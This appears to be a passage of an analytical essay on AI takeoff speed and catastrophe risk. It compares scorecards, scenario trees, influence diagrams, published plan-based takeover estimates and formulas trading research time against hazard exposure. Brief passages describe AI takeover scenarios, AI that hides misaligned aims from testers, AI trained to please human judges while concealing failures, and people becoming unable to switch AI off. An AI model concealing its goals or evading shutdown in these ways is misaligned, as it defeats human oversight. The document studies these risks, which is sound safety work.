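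Their reconstruction starts from the familiar advantages of a slow, continuous takeoff and adds that researchers can use each generation of AI to help align the next, which even a fairly quick takeoff allows if there are no sudden jumps. The next step is that early arrival makes a slow takeoff more likely, for which they cite cooperation as well as spare computing power. In 2023 there were only a few leading laboratories, all of them Western, and most acknowledged the danger. If AI took longer to arrive, there might be more laboratories, in more countries, taking less care. Part of the 2023 picture still held in 2026, when Forethought's Davidson described China as well behind in computing power and in its ability to develop leading algorithms.

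The case for hurrying also depends on a month during takeoff being worth more than a month before it. That is plausible for safety research, because researchers can then test very powerful systems, and for regulation, because governments often act only after they see a problem. One reader guessed that slowing down now would gain six months before takeoff but lose three months during it. On that estimate, hurrying makes sense if a month of takeoff is worth more than twice as much as a month beforehand. Another reader estimated that, for alignment research, a month of takeoff is worth ten times as much as an earlier month, which would make the three lost months worth 30 earlier ones.

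These figures are guesses. Critics replied that the speed of takeoff depends mostly on the technology, so companies that hurry AI's arrival may not get a slower takeoff. The writers also doubted their own ability to judge whether a slow takeoff would leave enough time to solve alignment or agree on a longer slowdown. If it would not, early arrival with a slow takeoff could be the safest available path and still be extremely dangerous.

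### A worked scorecard

The scores below are invented. A positive number favours slow takeoff, a negative one favours fast, and 2 means a strong effect.

| Factor | Equal weights | Research doubled | Racing doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | +2 | +4 | +2 |
| Institutional response | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Less concentration of power | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Racing | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Longer exposure | −1 | −1 | −1 |
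| Unreviewed steps | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Total** | **0** | **+2** | **−2** |

With equal weights, the six scores add up to zero. Someone who agrees with Cotton-Barratt and Ord that safety work might grow hundreds of times over could reasonably double the weight on research, which would put slow takeoff ahead by 2. Fast takeoff would be ahead by 2 if someone instead doubled the weight on racing because they think competition would make companies ignore that research. The equal-weight total is zero because large effects happen to cancel, not because speed makes no difference to risk.

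### Where scorecards go wrong

**Double counting** can change a scorecard's total even when nothing about the takeoff has changed. Suppose an analyst splits institutional response, scored +1, into three factors: early warnings, government action and outside control of unsafe projects. If each gets +1, the total rises from 0 to +2. An analyst can also count a cause and its effect as separate factors. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports four problems that Plan A is meant to ease by slowing down: loss of control of AI, too little time for governments, concentrated power and massive job loss. All four can be listed as reasons to slow down, but too little time for governments is one possible cause of losing control, so a card that scored both would count some of the same benefit twice.

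**Some factors depend on each other.** In the worked card, slow takeoff gets +1 for less concentration of power and −2 for racing, and both scores assume that rivals catch up. If they don't, both scores disappear and the total rises from 0 to +1. An analyst who removed only the racing score would get +2, and one who removed only the concentration score would get −1.

How much a factor matters can also depend on how dangerous AI would be otherwise. Davidson worries that computing power built up during Plan A would make a later takeoff much faster if the agreement collapsed. He argues that a takeoff 100 times faster can't add much risk if AI is already 99 percent likely to cause extinction, but could add a lot if the risk would have been 10 percent without a rapid takeoff.

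The review *plan a by ai 2040* replies that speed may not be a major cause of risk. Risk also depends on how much people know about alignment when the rapid phase begins, and after a slowdown they would know more. So the score for a faster takeoff after a slowdown depends on the score for research during the slowdown.

**The scores have no common unit.** Two people may fill in identical scorecards, with research at +2 and racing at −2, but mean different things by a strong effect. Suppose one thinks that in a slower takeoff, extra research would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.30 and racing would raise it by 0.10, while the other four factors cancel. If a takeoff has a cumulative hazard of 0.50, or a 39 percent chance of catastrophe, slowing it would lower that chance to 26 percent. If the other person reverses the sizes of the two effects, slowing it would raise the chance to 50 percent.

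The problem is worse when a scorecard combines different kinds of harm. Adding a point for preventing human extinction to a point for preventing a dictatorship requires first deciding how bad each would be.

Scoring each factor separately and summing the scores adds effects that actually multiply. Suppose AI carries a hazard of 2 percent a month, and a slowdown adds twelve months. Those months add 0.24 to the cumulative hazard if safety research achieves nothing, but only 0.06 if research has cut the monthly hazard to 0.5 percent by then. No fixed score for longer exposure can be right in both cases. Gan's model avoids this problem because safety knowledge scales the hazard down, so the benefit of learning more depends on how much danger remains.

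Multiplying factors instead of adding them can change a ranking. Forethought breaks the value of a future without AI takeover into the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, empowering people with good enough values, and avoiding later failures of moral reflection or bargaining. It multiplies them because a very good future needs all four. Multiplying Will's estimates puts 2027 a few percent ahead of 2045, but adding them puts 2045 very slightly ahead. His chance of good enough values falls from 16 percent in 2027 to 13.7 percent in 2045. On its own, that drop lowers the sum by 2.3 percentage points and the product by about a seventh.

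### What a scorecard is good for

People making a scorecard can notice something they had overlooked. Forethought's estimators initially thought the future would probably be better if AI arrived later, because early arrival seemed so chaotic. After filling in their table, they were no longer sure, because they had underestimated how much a later date would increase China's chance of gaining a decisive advantage. They warned that using a slightly different model, or repeating the exercise on another day, could easily change which date came out best. They considered the factors they had identified more important than the numbers.

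A scorecard also helps two people find where they disagree. If both expect severe racing but only one expects safety research to improve quickly, they can leave racing aside and discuss research. The scorecard can also show which factors need a proper model. In the worked card, the four smaller scores cancel, so the verdict depends on whether an extra month of research reduces risk more than an extra month of racing increases it.

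## Putting probabilities on scenarios and plans

Unlike a scorecard, a *scenario tree* includes the probability of catastrophe and how likely each kind of takeoff is. An analyst divides the future into scenarios, exactly one of which will happen, and estimates each scenario's probability and its *conditional risk*, the chance of catastrophe if that scenario happens. Multiplying the two gives the scenario's contribution, and the contributions add up to the total risk.

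The tree below uses invented numbers. It splits slow takeoff into two branches because rivals may or may not use the extra time to catch up.

| Scenario | Probability | Risk if it happens | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Slow takeoff, few developers | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Slow takeoff, many developers | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **32%** |

The two slow scenarios together contribute 12 percentage points to the total risk and have a combined probability of 60 percent, so the risk in a slow takeoff is 12/60, or 20 percent. Slow takeoff remains less risky than fast takeoff unless the risk with many developers exceeds 90 percent. In the worked scorecard, the scores for racing and for concentration of power both relied on the assumption that rivals catch up. The tree avoids this problem by using separate branches for rivals catching up and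 failing to catch up, each with a single risk that covers all the consequences.

We can use the table to estimate the effect of slowing takeoff by law only if we assume that the resulting takeoff would be as safe as one that is slow by nature. On that assumption, a government that made slow takeoff 10 percentage points more likely would reduce total risk by 3 points.

### Takeoff speed in an influence diagram

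Trees soon become unwieldy. A tree of six questions with three possible answers each has 729 branches. An *influence diagram* shows each question once and uses arrows to mark which answers change the odds of others.

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a large diagram of this kind, which grew out of an earlier map of disagreements by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. An arrow from one question to another means that knowing the answer to the first should change the estimate for the second, whether or not one causes the other.

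Takeoff speed is in the middle of the diagram and depends partly on whether AI improves itself so quickly that progress becomes almost vertical. If so, the economy in the model doubles in shorter and shorter times. Otherwise, it reaches a new steady growth rate, based largely on how much growth sped up in the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions. On those precedents alone, the economy might end up doubling every few days or weeks.

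Faster AI progress could lead to catastrophe in several ways. It leaves less time to catch and correct a misbehaving system, although this matters less if developers have solved alignment before building it. Faster growth also helps the leading project pull away from its rivals, and may give it more reason to keep its discoveries secret. Even if no single project wins, rapid growth could make society dependent on AI, and people may then be unable to switch it off when it goes wrong.

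One calculation in the model uses growth speed and the leader's head start to estimate whether a project could outgrow the rest of the world before anyone caught up. A project that starts with 0.1 percent of world output, while everyone else's output barely grows, needs about ten doublings to reach half of the total. A one-year lead is long enough if the project doubles every month, but if it doubles every year, rivals a year behind would catch up while it was still tiny. Half of world output is meant as an upper bound on what a takeover would require, since people have taken over countries through politics with far fewer resources.

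The modellers planned to collect probabilities from experts and run the diagram many times with random draws from those estimates. By 2022 they had software that could accept such numbers. But *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, an earlier account of how they meant to collect them, describes methods that the team had tried only on its own members. The diagram is therefore useful for seeing how speed might matter, but it does not estimate how much.

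### Fast and slow takeovers

Takeover scenarios differ in speed, in how many AI systems take over, and in those systems' goals. Sorting seven well-known scenarios by speed and number of systems gives four groups. "Fast" here means a sudden jump in ability, which is different from a short takeoff.

| | One AI system or project | Many AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **Sudden jump** | A single AI rapidly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's | Several AIs become superintelligent within months, divide up the world and use up resources that people need |
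| **Gradual progress** | A leading project slowly builds an unbeatable advantage | AIs run more and more of the economy until people lose control, either bit by bit or in a cascade of failures |

Either a gradual or a sudden takeoff can therefore end with one winner or several. An analyst who assumes that gradual progress always leads to many AI systems would leave out the scenario in which the leading project slowly builds an unbeatable advantage.

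The gradual scenarios also differ in how much warning people get. If developers train AI systems simply to maximise production, small accidents are likely to be early and frequent, and only intense competition would explain why people carried on. Fewer failures are visible if developers instead train AI to make the world look good to human judges, and quick fixes can make matters worse by hiding the problem until the systems are more powerful. An analyst's estimate of the risk of catastrophe given a slow takeoff therefore depends on which of these scenarios they have in mind.

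Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed AI safety and governance researchers in 2021 about stories like these. The respondents expected the single sudden superintelligence and two of the gradual stories to account for about half of existential catastrophes from AI. This estimate describes how catastrophes divide among stories, but the risk in each also depends on how likely each kind of takeoff is. For example, if 60 percent of catastrophes would follow a fast takeoff and fast takeoffs are also 60 percent likely, they are as dangerous as slow ones. If fast takeoffs are only 20 percent likely, they are six times as dangerous as slow ones.

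### Risk under different plans

Some researchers have published conditional risk estimates, but the condition is usually a plan for handling AI rather than a takeoff speed. *Plans A, B, C, and D for Misalignment Risk* (October 2025), by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorts futures by how much political will there is to prevent AI takeover. It gives a probability for each future and the risk within it.

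| Greenblatt's plan | Probability | Takeover risk | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: an international agreement spreads takeoff over about ten years | 5% | 7% | 0.4% |
| B: the US government helps secure one to three years for safety work | 10% | 13% | 1.3% |
| C: the leading company spends its own lead, a matter of months | 25% | 20% | 5.0% |
| D: the leading company mostly presses on, with a small team working on the risk | 45% | 45% | 20.3% |
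| E: almost no will to act | 15% | 75% | 11.3% |

The contributions sum to about 38 percent. Moving from Plan D to Plan C adds only months but lowers the risk by 25 points, while moving from B to A adds many years and lowers it by 6. On Greenblatt's numbers, a company's willingness to use the time it has matters more than several extra years. But the plans differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of speed. A world that signs an international agreement has probably seen stronger evidence of danger, and may be better governed.

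The AI Futures Project gives an example of an 18-month takeoff with a 75 percent risk of irreversible AI takeover at full speed. Enforced limits on risk lower that to around 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China. The cumulative hazard falls from 1.39 to 0.51.

AI Futures Project translates the 40 percent into an average of roughly 1 percent a month, assuming three leading companies. This works if each company runs that risk separately, so that together they add 0.03 to the cumulative hazard every month. After 17 months the hazard reaches 0.51, which corresponds to a probability of about 40 percent. If the limits stretched takeoff to 30 months, each company would have to average less than 0.6 percent a month to keep the total at 40 percent.

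Delay accounts for only part of the 35-point drop in risk in this example. A company that has to stay under a risk limit also has reason to withdraw a model caught misbehaving, or to use a less efficient design that is easier to monitor. AI Futures Project sees these added incentives as an advantage over rules that merely slow companies down.

In an interview recorded in July, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if governments carry out Plan A, which involves a much longer delay (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction, and its creators think Plan A or something like it has a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Kokotajlo thinks that under current conditions, AIs would more likely than not turn on people.

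Kokotajlo's reasons for wanting so much time also help explain why some risk remains. A clever AI with bad aims may hide them until it is too late to act, so developers can't simply test for the problem and fix it. They may have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and redo a training run, perhaps with a different design. He thinks even a decade would probably be too short if only humans did the research, but a few years might be enough if a huge number of trustworthy AIs did it, working much faster than people.

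His figures don't quite form a probability tree, because "current conditions" doesn't cover every future without Plan A, and AIs could turn on people without causing a total catastrophe. As an illustration, suppose Plan A would cut the risk by three quarters, from 60 percent to 15 percent. Total risk is then about 58 percent if Plan A has a 5 percent chance of happening and 51 percent if it has a 20 percent chance. The plan barely changes the forecast when it is unlikely to happen, but it may still be well worth pursuing, since every 10 percentage points added to its chances would remove 4.5 points of risk.

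The 15 percent might be an average of two very different futures. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls the collapse of the agreement the biggest danger of going too slowly, and notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Other dangers are that a country might secretly train a powerful system on hidden chips, or that better technology might let almost anyone build one. Suppose the agreement has an 80 percent chance of holding, and the risk is 5 percent if it holds and 55 percent if it collapses. The total risk is 15 percent, but 11 of those 15 points come from collapse, so strengthening the agreement would be the priority. If the risk were 15 percent either way, there would be more reason to concentrate on alignment.

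### Forecasts that leave out speed

The best-known estimates of AI risk do not give separate figures for fast and slow takeoff. In September 2022 the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, provided that no other catastrophe came first. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2025) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power.

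AI Futures Project's 75 percent applies only to a takeoff at full speed, while Samotsvety's figure is an average over fast takeoffs, slow ones, and futures in which advanced AI doesn't arrive by 2100. The difference therefore doesn't show that AI Futures Project is three times as worried as Samotsvety. Someone could accept both figures if they thought a full-speed takeoff had at most a one-in-three chance of happening by 2100. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, a collection of published estimates, warns that the estimates also differ in what counts as doom and in the period they cover.

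A forecaster's expected arrival date also cannot substitute for the missing condition, because early arrival is compatible with a gradual takeoff, as Sarma and colleagues note.

Forecasters can leave out takeoff speed because the basic argument for AI risk doesn't depend on it. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that powerful AI agents with bad objectives may have an incentive to disempower people, and treats a sudden or concentrated takeoff as inessential. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's *AI Survival Stories* also sorts possible futures without reference to speed. It says humanity survives if at least one of four safeguards holds: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, people ban it, its goals are safe, or people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems.

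Leaving out takeoff speed can still distort the answer if speed affects several safeguards at once. Suppose the last two safeguards each have an 80 percent chance of failing in a fast takeoff and a 20 percent chance in a slow one. If the two speeds are equally likely, each safeguard fails half the time, and multiplying those averages gives a 25 percent risk that both fail. The correct risk is 34 percent, the average of 64 percent for fast takeoffs and 4 percent for slow ones.

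Cappelen and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating each safeguard's chance of failure on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. In the example, if alignment fails, the takeoff is 80 percent likely to be fast, which raises the chance that oversight also fails from 50 to 68 percent. Multiplying 68 percent by the 50 percent chance that alignment fails gives 34 percent, the right answer. But a forecaster has to remember to make this adjustment, and is less likely to forget it when the estimate is split by takeoff speed.

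### Are the numbers worth having?

Critics object that nobody can estimate these probabilities. There are no past AI takeovers to count, and a forecaster who says 15 percent gets little feedback on whether 5 or 50 would have been better. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* concedes that long-term forecasts in this field are extremely unreliable, but argues that anyone deciding whether to slow AI down relies on probabilities anyway, and that stating them lets other people see and challenge the assumptions. The modellers also proposed adding the unreliability of forecasting to the diagram as a separate uncertainty, so that a user who distrusts long-term forecasts would place less confidence in the diagram's conclusions.

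The reply is persuasive about the need to choose, but it doesn't make the answers any better. In Grace and colleagues' survey, the median answer was 5 percent for the general question and 10 percent when the question specified that the catastrophe would come from people's inability to control AI. The general question already covers such catastrophes, so they can't be more likely than the total. Different respondents answered the two versions, but the size of the gap suggests that wording strongly affects the numbers.

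Experts may also mean different things by the same words, and asking when a certain kind of AI will arrive is little use if they disagree about what would count. The team behind the influence diagram therefore began with an exercise in which people sort cards with AI safety terms into groups and explain their choices. It is also unclear whom to ask, because the researchers who understand the arguments best may be worse at forecasting than skilled generalists.

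Averaging experts' opinions can also distort the total risk. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a thesis chapter that builds on the MTAIR work, notes that experts often have different models in mind. Suppose one expert thinks a fast takeoff is 90 percent likely and carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, while another thinks it is 10 percent likely and carries a 90 percent risk. Both consider slow takeoff safe, so both put total risk at 9 percent. Averaging their answers to each question gives a 50 percent chance of fast takeoff and a 50 percent risk if it happens, or 25 percent overall. Calculating each expert's total before averaging avoids this and gives 9 percent.

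People also disagree about whether breaking a forecast into pieces improves it. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* sets out a method that divides a danger such as cyberattacks into scenarios, then estimates how often attackers try each one, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm they would do. One objection is that experts would do better if they were simply given a description of the AI and asked for the total risk. Krys, one of the modellers, replies that in their workshops a more detailed model worked better for collecting estimates. But small errors can grow when an analyst combines the estimates. If catastrophe requires six steps, each with a true probability of 80 percent, and an expert says 90 percent for each, the estimated risk is 53 percent instead of 26 percent.

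Experts can learn from past cyberattacks, which are frequent, but they have no past AI takeovers to learn from. Assessors of takeover risk may also be under pressure to reach a particular answer. AI Futures Project expects companies to try to persuade assessors that their systems are safe, and worries that a government could use subjective risk judgments to punish a company it disliked. The group would rather start with limits on computing power, which are easier to check, and move to risk limits once competent assessors exist.

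The exact figures matter less for choosing between fast and slow takeoff than whether reasonable changes to them would reverse the ranking. In the tree at the start of this section, doubling the risk of both slow scenarios raises the overall risk of a slow takeoff to 40 percent, still below the 50 percent for a fast one. Tripling them raises it to 60 percent and reverses the ranking. Someone who doubts that experts can estimate these risks to within a factor of three therefore has good reason to distrust the tree's ranking.

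## Weighing research time against time exposed to danger

A scenario tree requires someone to judge the risk of each kind of takeoff directly. A model calculates that risk from smaller quantities, such as how dangerous each month is and how much researchers learn in it. These are also hard to estimate, but sometimes the verdict depends on only one or two ratios between them. The simplest useful model has one developer and no rivals.

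### When to stop waiting

Deciding when to launch a superintelligence that is ready is easier than deciding how long takeoff should last. In 2021 Binder published what Bostrom describes as a minimalist model of this choice. In the model, a launch either succeeds and ends all other dangers, or kills everyone. Until the launch, humanity faces a constant background hazard from dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, while safety research raises the chance that the launch will succeed.

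For things to go well, humanity has to survive until the launch and the launch has to succeed, so the two probabilities multiply. Suppose a launch has a 50 percent chance of success today and would have a 51 percent chance next year, a proportional gain of 2 percent. If the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, waiting a year raises the overall chance from 50 percent to 0.999 × 51, or 50.9 percent. In general, waiting helps while the proportional yearly gain in the chance of success is larger than the background hazard, and the best time to launch is when the two are equal.

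The gain from another year of research shrinks as the system becomes safer. If research removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year, a year's work raises the chance of success from 50 to 55 percent when the risk is 50 percent, but only from 99 to 99.1 percent when the risk is 1 percent. That smaller gain is about what humanity loses to the background hazard by waiting a year. The best time to launch is therefore when AI risk has fallen to about 1 percent, which takes about 38 years starting from 50 percent.

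In general, the risk to accept at launch is

AI risk at launch = b / (b + r)

where b is the background hazard per year and r is the rate at which AI risk falls, about 0.105 for a fall of 10 percent a year.

This result depends on how research progresses. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* assumes that AI risk falls by about one percentage point a year, so the last point takes no longer to remove than the first. The proportional gain from waiting is then always at least 1 percent a year, which exceeds the background hazard of 0.1 percent, so it is best to wait the full 50 years, until hardly any AI risk remains.

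With a constant background hazard, catastrophe is certain if humanity waits forever, so humanity should eventually launch the system no matter how dangerous it is. If a launch today has a 50 percent chance of success, waiting more than about 700 years can't be worthwhile even if the system becomes perfectly safe, because by then humanity is less than 50 percent likely to have survived. This conclusion depends on the assumption that only superintelligence can lower the background hazard.

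### Why some people would launch sooner

An actor concerned mainly with its own survival may accept more AI risk, because it can be destroyed by events that humanity would survive. A government might estimate its own chance of being destroyed in a nuclear war at 1 percent a year, ten times the background hazard in the example. Following the same rule, it would launch after about 17 years instead of 38, when AI risk was still almost 9 percent. Humanity's chance of a good outcome would then be about 90 percent instead of 95 percent.

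The background hazard is even higher if only people alive today count, because it then includes ordinary deaths. In Bostrom's basic calculation, where people have 40 years left on average, this hazard is about 2.5 percent a year. If AI risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 9.4 years, when the risk is still about 19 percent. The table shows how the best wait changes with the speed of safety progress.

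| AI risk removed each year | Best wait, starting from a 50% risk |
|---|---|
| 0% to 1% | None |
| 10% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 1 year |

It makes sense to wait longest when safety research is progressing at a moderate pace, because very slow progress makes waiting pointless and very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary. So if safety research is going badly, that alone isn't a reason to wait longer.

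Differences in acceptable risk could also make a safety discovery harmful, but only if it prompts a launch that would otherwise have been prevented. Suppose AI risk is 12 percent and the government in the example is waiting for it to fall below 9 percent, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait until 1 percent. A new safety method that cuts the risk to 8 percent would lead the government to launch at once. Without the method, ordinary progress would have brought the risk below 9 percent in about three years, and the government would have launched then, at slightly higher risk. The discovery therefore does harm only if something else, such as a treaty, would have stopped the launch in the meantime.

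During a takeoff, much of the danger of waiting comes from AI systems that are already running. Gan applies the same reasoning to this case. Another month of research removes a fraction of all the hazard still to come, but the current systems remain dangerous for a month longer. The *value of a month* is the resulting fall in cumulative hazard:

value of a month = (fraction removed × hazard still ahead) − current state hazard

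At the start of Gan's 18-month takeoff, a month of research cuts the remaining hazard of 1.386 by about 8.6%, or 0.119. Keeping the first system for another month adds only 0.002, because that system is not very dangerous. The extra month therefore reduces total hazard by 0.117. It would increase total hazard if the system were dangerous enough or research slow enough.

### When faster progress is safer

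Trammell and Aschenbrenner study the same trade-off for technology as a whole. They first assume all the danger is state hazard, which depends only on which technologies exist. In that case, moving through the same technology levels twice as fast halves the cumulative hazard from those levels.

Faster progress would bring risky technologies sooner, which might make it seem more dangerous to people living through it, but it would also end the risky period sooner. In one simulation, the hazard today is about 0.1 percent a year and the chance of long-term survival is about 65 percent. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points, because humanity skips a decade of danger.

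Speed helps in this way only if technology eventually becomes safe. If the hazard never falls towards zero, a catastrophe is eventually certain, and a temporary burst of progress can't change that. Everything that affects the hazard also has to speed up together, which is a serious limitation for AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve as time passes, regardless of how fast technology advances. In one version, technology grows roughly with the square root of time, the cumulative hazard is 2, and humanity has a 14 percent chance of survival. If technology instead grows with time to the power of 1.5, safety measures never catch up and the chance of survival is zero.

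An AI takeoff could resemble the counterexample, because researchers need time to run experiments and understand the results, and a faster takeoff leaves them fewer months for both. The first model would fit better if AI sped up safety research as much as it sped up everything else.

The effect of speed on step hazard is less clear, because it depends on how the danger per month changes with the pace. Doubling the pace halves the number of months, so if it also doubles the danger per month, the total stays the same. This is the usual assumption, and the economist Chad Jones makes it in models that compare developing technology to Russian roulette. But if doubling the pace quadruples the danger per month, the total doubles. That might happen if developers who try several new methods at once have trouble telling which one caused a problem.

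If haste has this effect, slowing down can help even when nobody does any safety research. Suppose the state hazard is 0.03 a month and the total step hazard is 3 divided by the length of takeoff in months. A five-month takeoff then has a cumulative hazard of 0.15 + 0.60 = 0.75, or a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. A ten-month takeoff has 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60, or 45 percent. A twenty-month takeoff has 0.60 + 0.15 = 0.75, the same as the five-month one, because the extra exposure cancels the benefit of taking each step more slowly.

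The 2025 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, as quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post, reaches the same general conclusion. When faster experimentation makes step hazard worse, there can be a pace beyond which going faster is less safe. But the safest pace is never zero as long as there is any state hazard.

Governments can make speed safer by responding to it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suppose that the hazard rate is proportional to the pace of progress raised to some power. Without any policy response, faster progress raises the total risk if that power is greater than 1. If a government already balances safety against consumption in the best possible way, the threshold is higher:

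threshold = 1 + β / (γ − 1)

Here β measures how strongly the hazard falls when society gives up consumption for safety, and γ, which must be above 1, measures how quickly extra consumption loses value to people. Their simulation of state hazard sets β to 2 and γ to 1.5, which gives a threshold of 5.

The threshold rises because one precaution can protect against several new dangers. For example, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens works just as well if ten laboratories are running risky experiments as if one is. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that this isn't true of all precautions, since every laboratory needs its own safety equipment. They also note that Shulman and Thornley think governments' actual response to existential risk is far from the best possible. Much of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for good policy depends on people getting richer and demanding more safety,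 and an 18-month takeoff would leave little time for that.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that someone who cares only about reducing risk should prefer faster AI development, provided that AI speeds up all areas of technology, hazard does not rise much faster than the pace of progress, and policymakers balance safety and consumption well. They say their result does not address whether to slow particular kinds of AI development. 2PM overlooks this when it treats the paper as a case against slowing down in general.

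### A formula for one developer

The next model puts state hazard, step hazard and safety research together. It has four inputs:

- **T** is the length of takeoff in months.
- **h** is the state hazard per month before any safety research.
- **k** is the total step hazard of the whole takeoff before any safety research.
- **s** is *safety productivity*, the rate at which a month of safety research lowers the hazard of everything that follows.

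Capability rises evenly, so the step hazard is spread evenly over the takeoff at k/T a month. Without research, the hazard rate would be h + k/T throughout. Research lowers both parts by the same proportion, so after t months the hazard rate is

(h + k/T) × e^(−st)

With s at 0.086, each month of research removes about 8 percent of the remaining hazard, which halves it every eight months. Adding up the hazard rate from the start of takeoff to the end gives the cumulative hazard:

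H = (h + k/T) × (1 − e^(−sT)) / s

The last part, (1 − e^(−sT))/s, converts the length of the takeoff into the equivalent number of months at the original hazard rate. For an 18-month takeoff with s at 0.086, it is about 9.2, so research has made the 18 months only as dangerous as 9.2 months would be at that rate. If h is 0.03 and k is 1, the original rate is 0.03 + 1/18, or 0.0856 a month. Multiplying that by 9.2 gives an H of about 0.78 and a 54 percent probability of catastrophe.

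If research achieves nothing, s is zero and the formula reduces to H = hT + k, the sum of state and step hazard. A longer takeoff is then always more dangerous.

Gan's model has the same basic structure, but state and step hazard change as AI becomes more capable, and safety research depends on how much computing power it gets. The value of 0.086 for s also comes from Gan, who worked backwards from AI Futures Project's estimates of 75 percent without limits on risk and about 40 percent with them. Gan treated those limits as equivalent to a twelve-month pause at the start of takeoff, and s has to be about 0.086 for a year of research to make that much difference. The value is therefore inferred from judgment and has not been measured.

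The table gives the probability of catastrophe for several values of s, with h set to 0.03 and k set to 1. Both values are invented to show how the model works.

| Takeoff length | s = 0 | s = 0.02 | s = 0.04 | s = 0.086 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | 63% | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 6 months | 69% | 67% | 65% | 60% |
| 18 months | 79% | 73% | 67% | 54% |
| 5 years | 94% | 80% | 65% | 42% |
| 10 years | 99% | 82% | 61% | 36% |

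An instant takeoff leaves no time for research or exposure, so its risk comes entirely from step hazard and is the same in every column. With s at 0.086, research halves the danger every eight months, and a longer takeoff is always safer. With s at 0.02, halving the danger takes almost three years, and a five-year takeoff is much more dangerous than a six-month one. Two people who agree about how dangerous AI is could therefore give opposite advice because they disagree about how quickly research reduces the danger.

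### How productive research has to be

The formula has two thresholds, and both depend on the ratio of state hazard to step hazard.

**If s is greater than 2h/k, a slower takeoff is always safer.** Lengthening a very short takeoff by one month adds h of state hazard, but it also gives researchers more time before each step. This extra time ranges from almost none for the first steps to a full month for the last. The average is half a month, which lowers the total step hazard by about sk/2. Slowing down therefore helps if sk/2 is greater than h, which is the same as s being greater than 2h/k. The formula implies that if slowing a very short takeoff helps, slowing a longer one does too.

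With h at 0.03 and k at 1, this threshold is 0.06 a month. Each extra month of takeoff therefore reduces the risk only if research is fast enough to halve the danger in a little under a year. The factor of 2 appears because the steps are spread evenly. If all the step hazard came in one jump at the end, the full extra month of research would reduce all of it, and the threshold would be h/k.

**If s is less than 2h/k, the risk first rises and then falls as takeoff gets longer.** It rises because the extra exposure initially adds more risk than researchers' learning removes. In a long enough takeoff, researchers learn so much before most of the steps that the step hazard almost disappears. The state hazard also fades, and its total over an endless takeoff would be h/s. A very slow takeoff is therefore safer than an instant one only if h/s is less than k, so **s must be greater than h/k**, which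 is 0.03 in the example.

When s is 0.04, between the two thresholds, the risk rises from 63 percent for an instant takeoff to a peak of 67 percent for one lasting about 28 months. It doesn't fall back to 63 percent until takeoff lasts about seven and a half years. A government that lengthened takeoff from six months to two years would therefore raise the risk slightly, but lengthening it to ten years would lower the risk. When s is between the thresholds, it makes sense to support a long slowdown but oppose a short one.

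When s is 0.02, below both thresholds, the risk peaks at about 82.5 percent for a takeoff of around eleven years. It then falls very slowly but stays above about 78 percent, so even an endless takeoff is more dangerous than an instant one.

Because the thresholds depend on h/k, people can make a slow takeoff safer without speeding up research. Suppose better security against theft and stricter limits on what AI systems may do halve the state hazard, from 0.03 to 0.015 a month. The upper threshold then falls from 0.06 to 0.03. With s at 0.04, the risk falls from about 65 percent to 62 percent for a six-month takeoff, and from about 65 percent to 51 percent for a five-year one. Extra time therefore reduces risk more when security is better, and a slowdown that leaves poorly guarded models running loses much of its benefit.

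Measures that make each step safer have the opposite effect. If developers find a training method that halves k and leaves h unchanged, total risk falls but both thresholds double. Further research then has less step hazard to remove, so an extra month is more likely to add more risk than it removes. An optimist about alignment may reasonably want a shorter takeoff than a pessimist, even if they agree about how quickly research progresses.

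### What the formula leaves out

In the formula, capability rises at a constant rate, but a takeoff driven by AI research would probably speed up and become most dangerous near the end. The formula also holds research productivity constant, although researchers may learn more from stronger systems. It leaves out rivals, who could add hazards of their own or overtake a developer that slows down. Each finding protects people immediately in the formula, but real developers would need time to apply it.

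The formula also assumes that lessons learned in the first month reduce danger just as much in the last. If they don't carry over to stronger systems, which was Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023, a long takeoff is less beneficial.

Research might also run out of useful things to find. In the formula, it removes the same fraction of the remaining danger every month, so the hazard eventually becomes negligible. Suppose instead that research can never remove more than 90 percent of the original danger. A small state hazard then remains however long takeoff lasts, and it keeps adding to the total risk. With s at 0.086, the risk is 58 percent for an 18-month takeoff, 53 percent for a five-year one and 58 percent again for a ten-year one. In that case, even productive research justifies only a limited slowdown, unless people can also reduce the danger it leaves behind.

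## Placing the extra time within the takeoff

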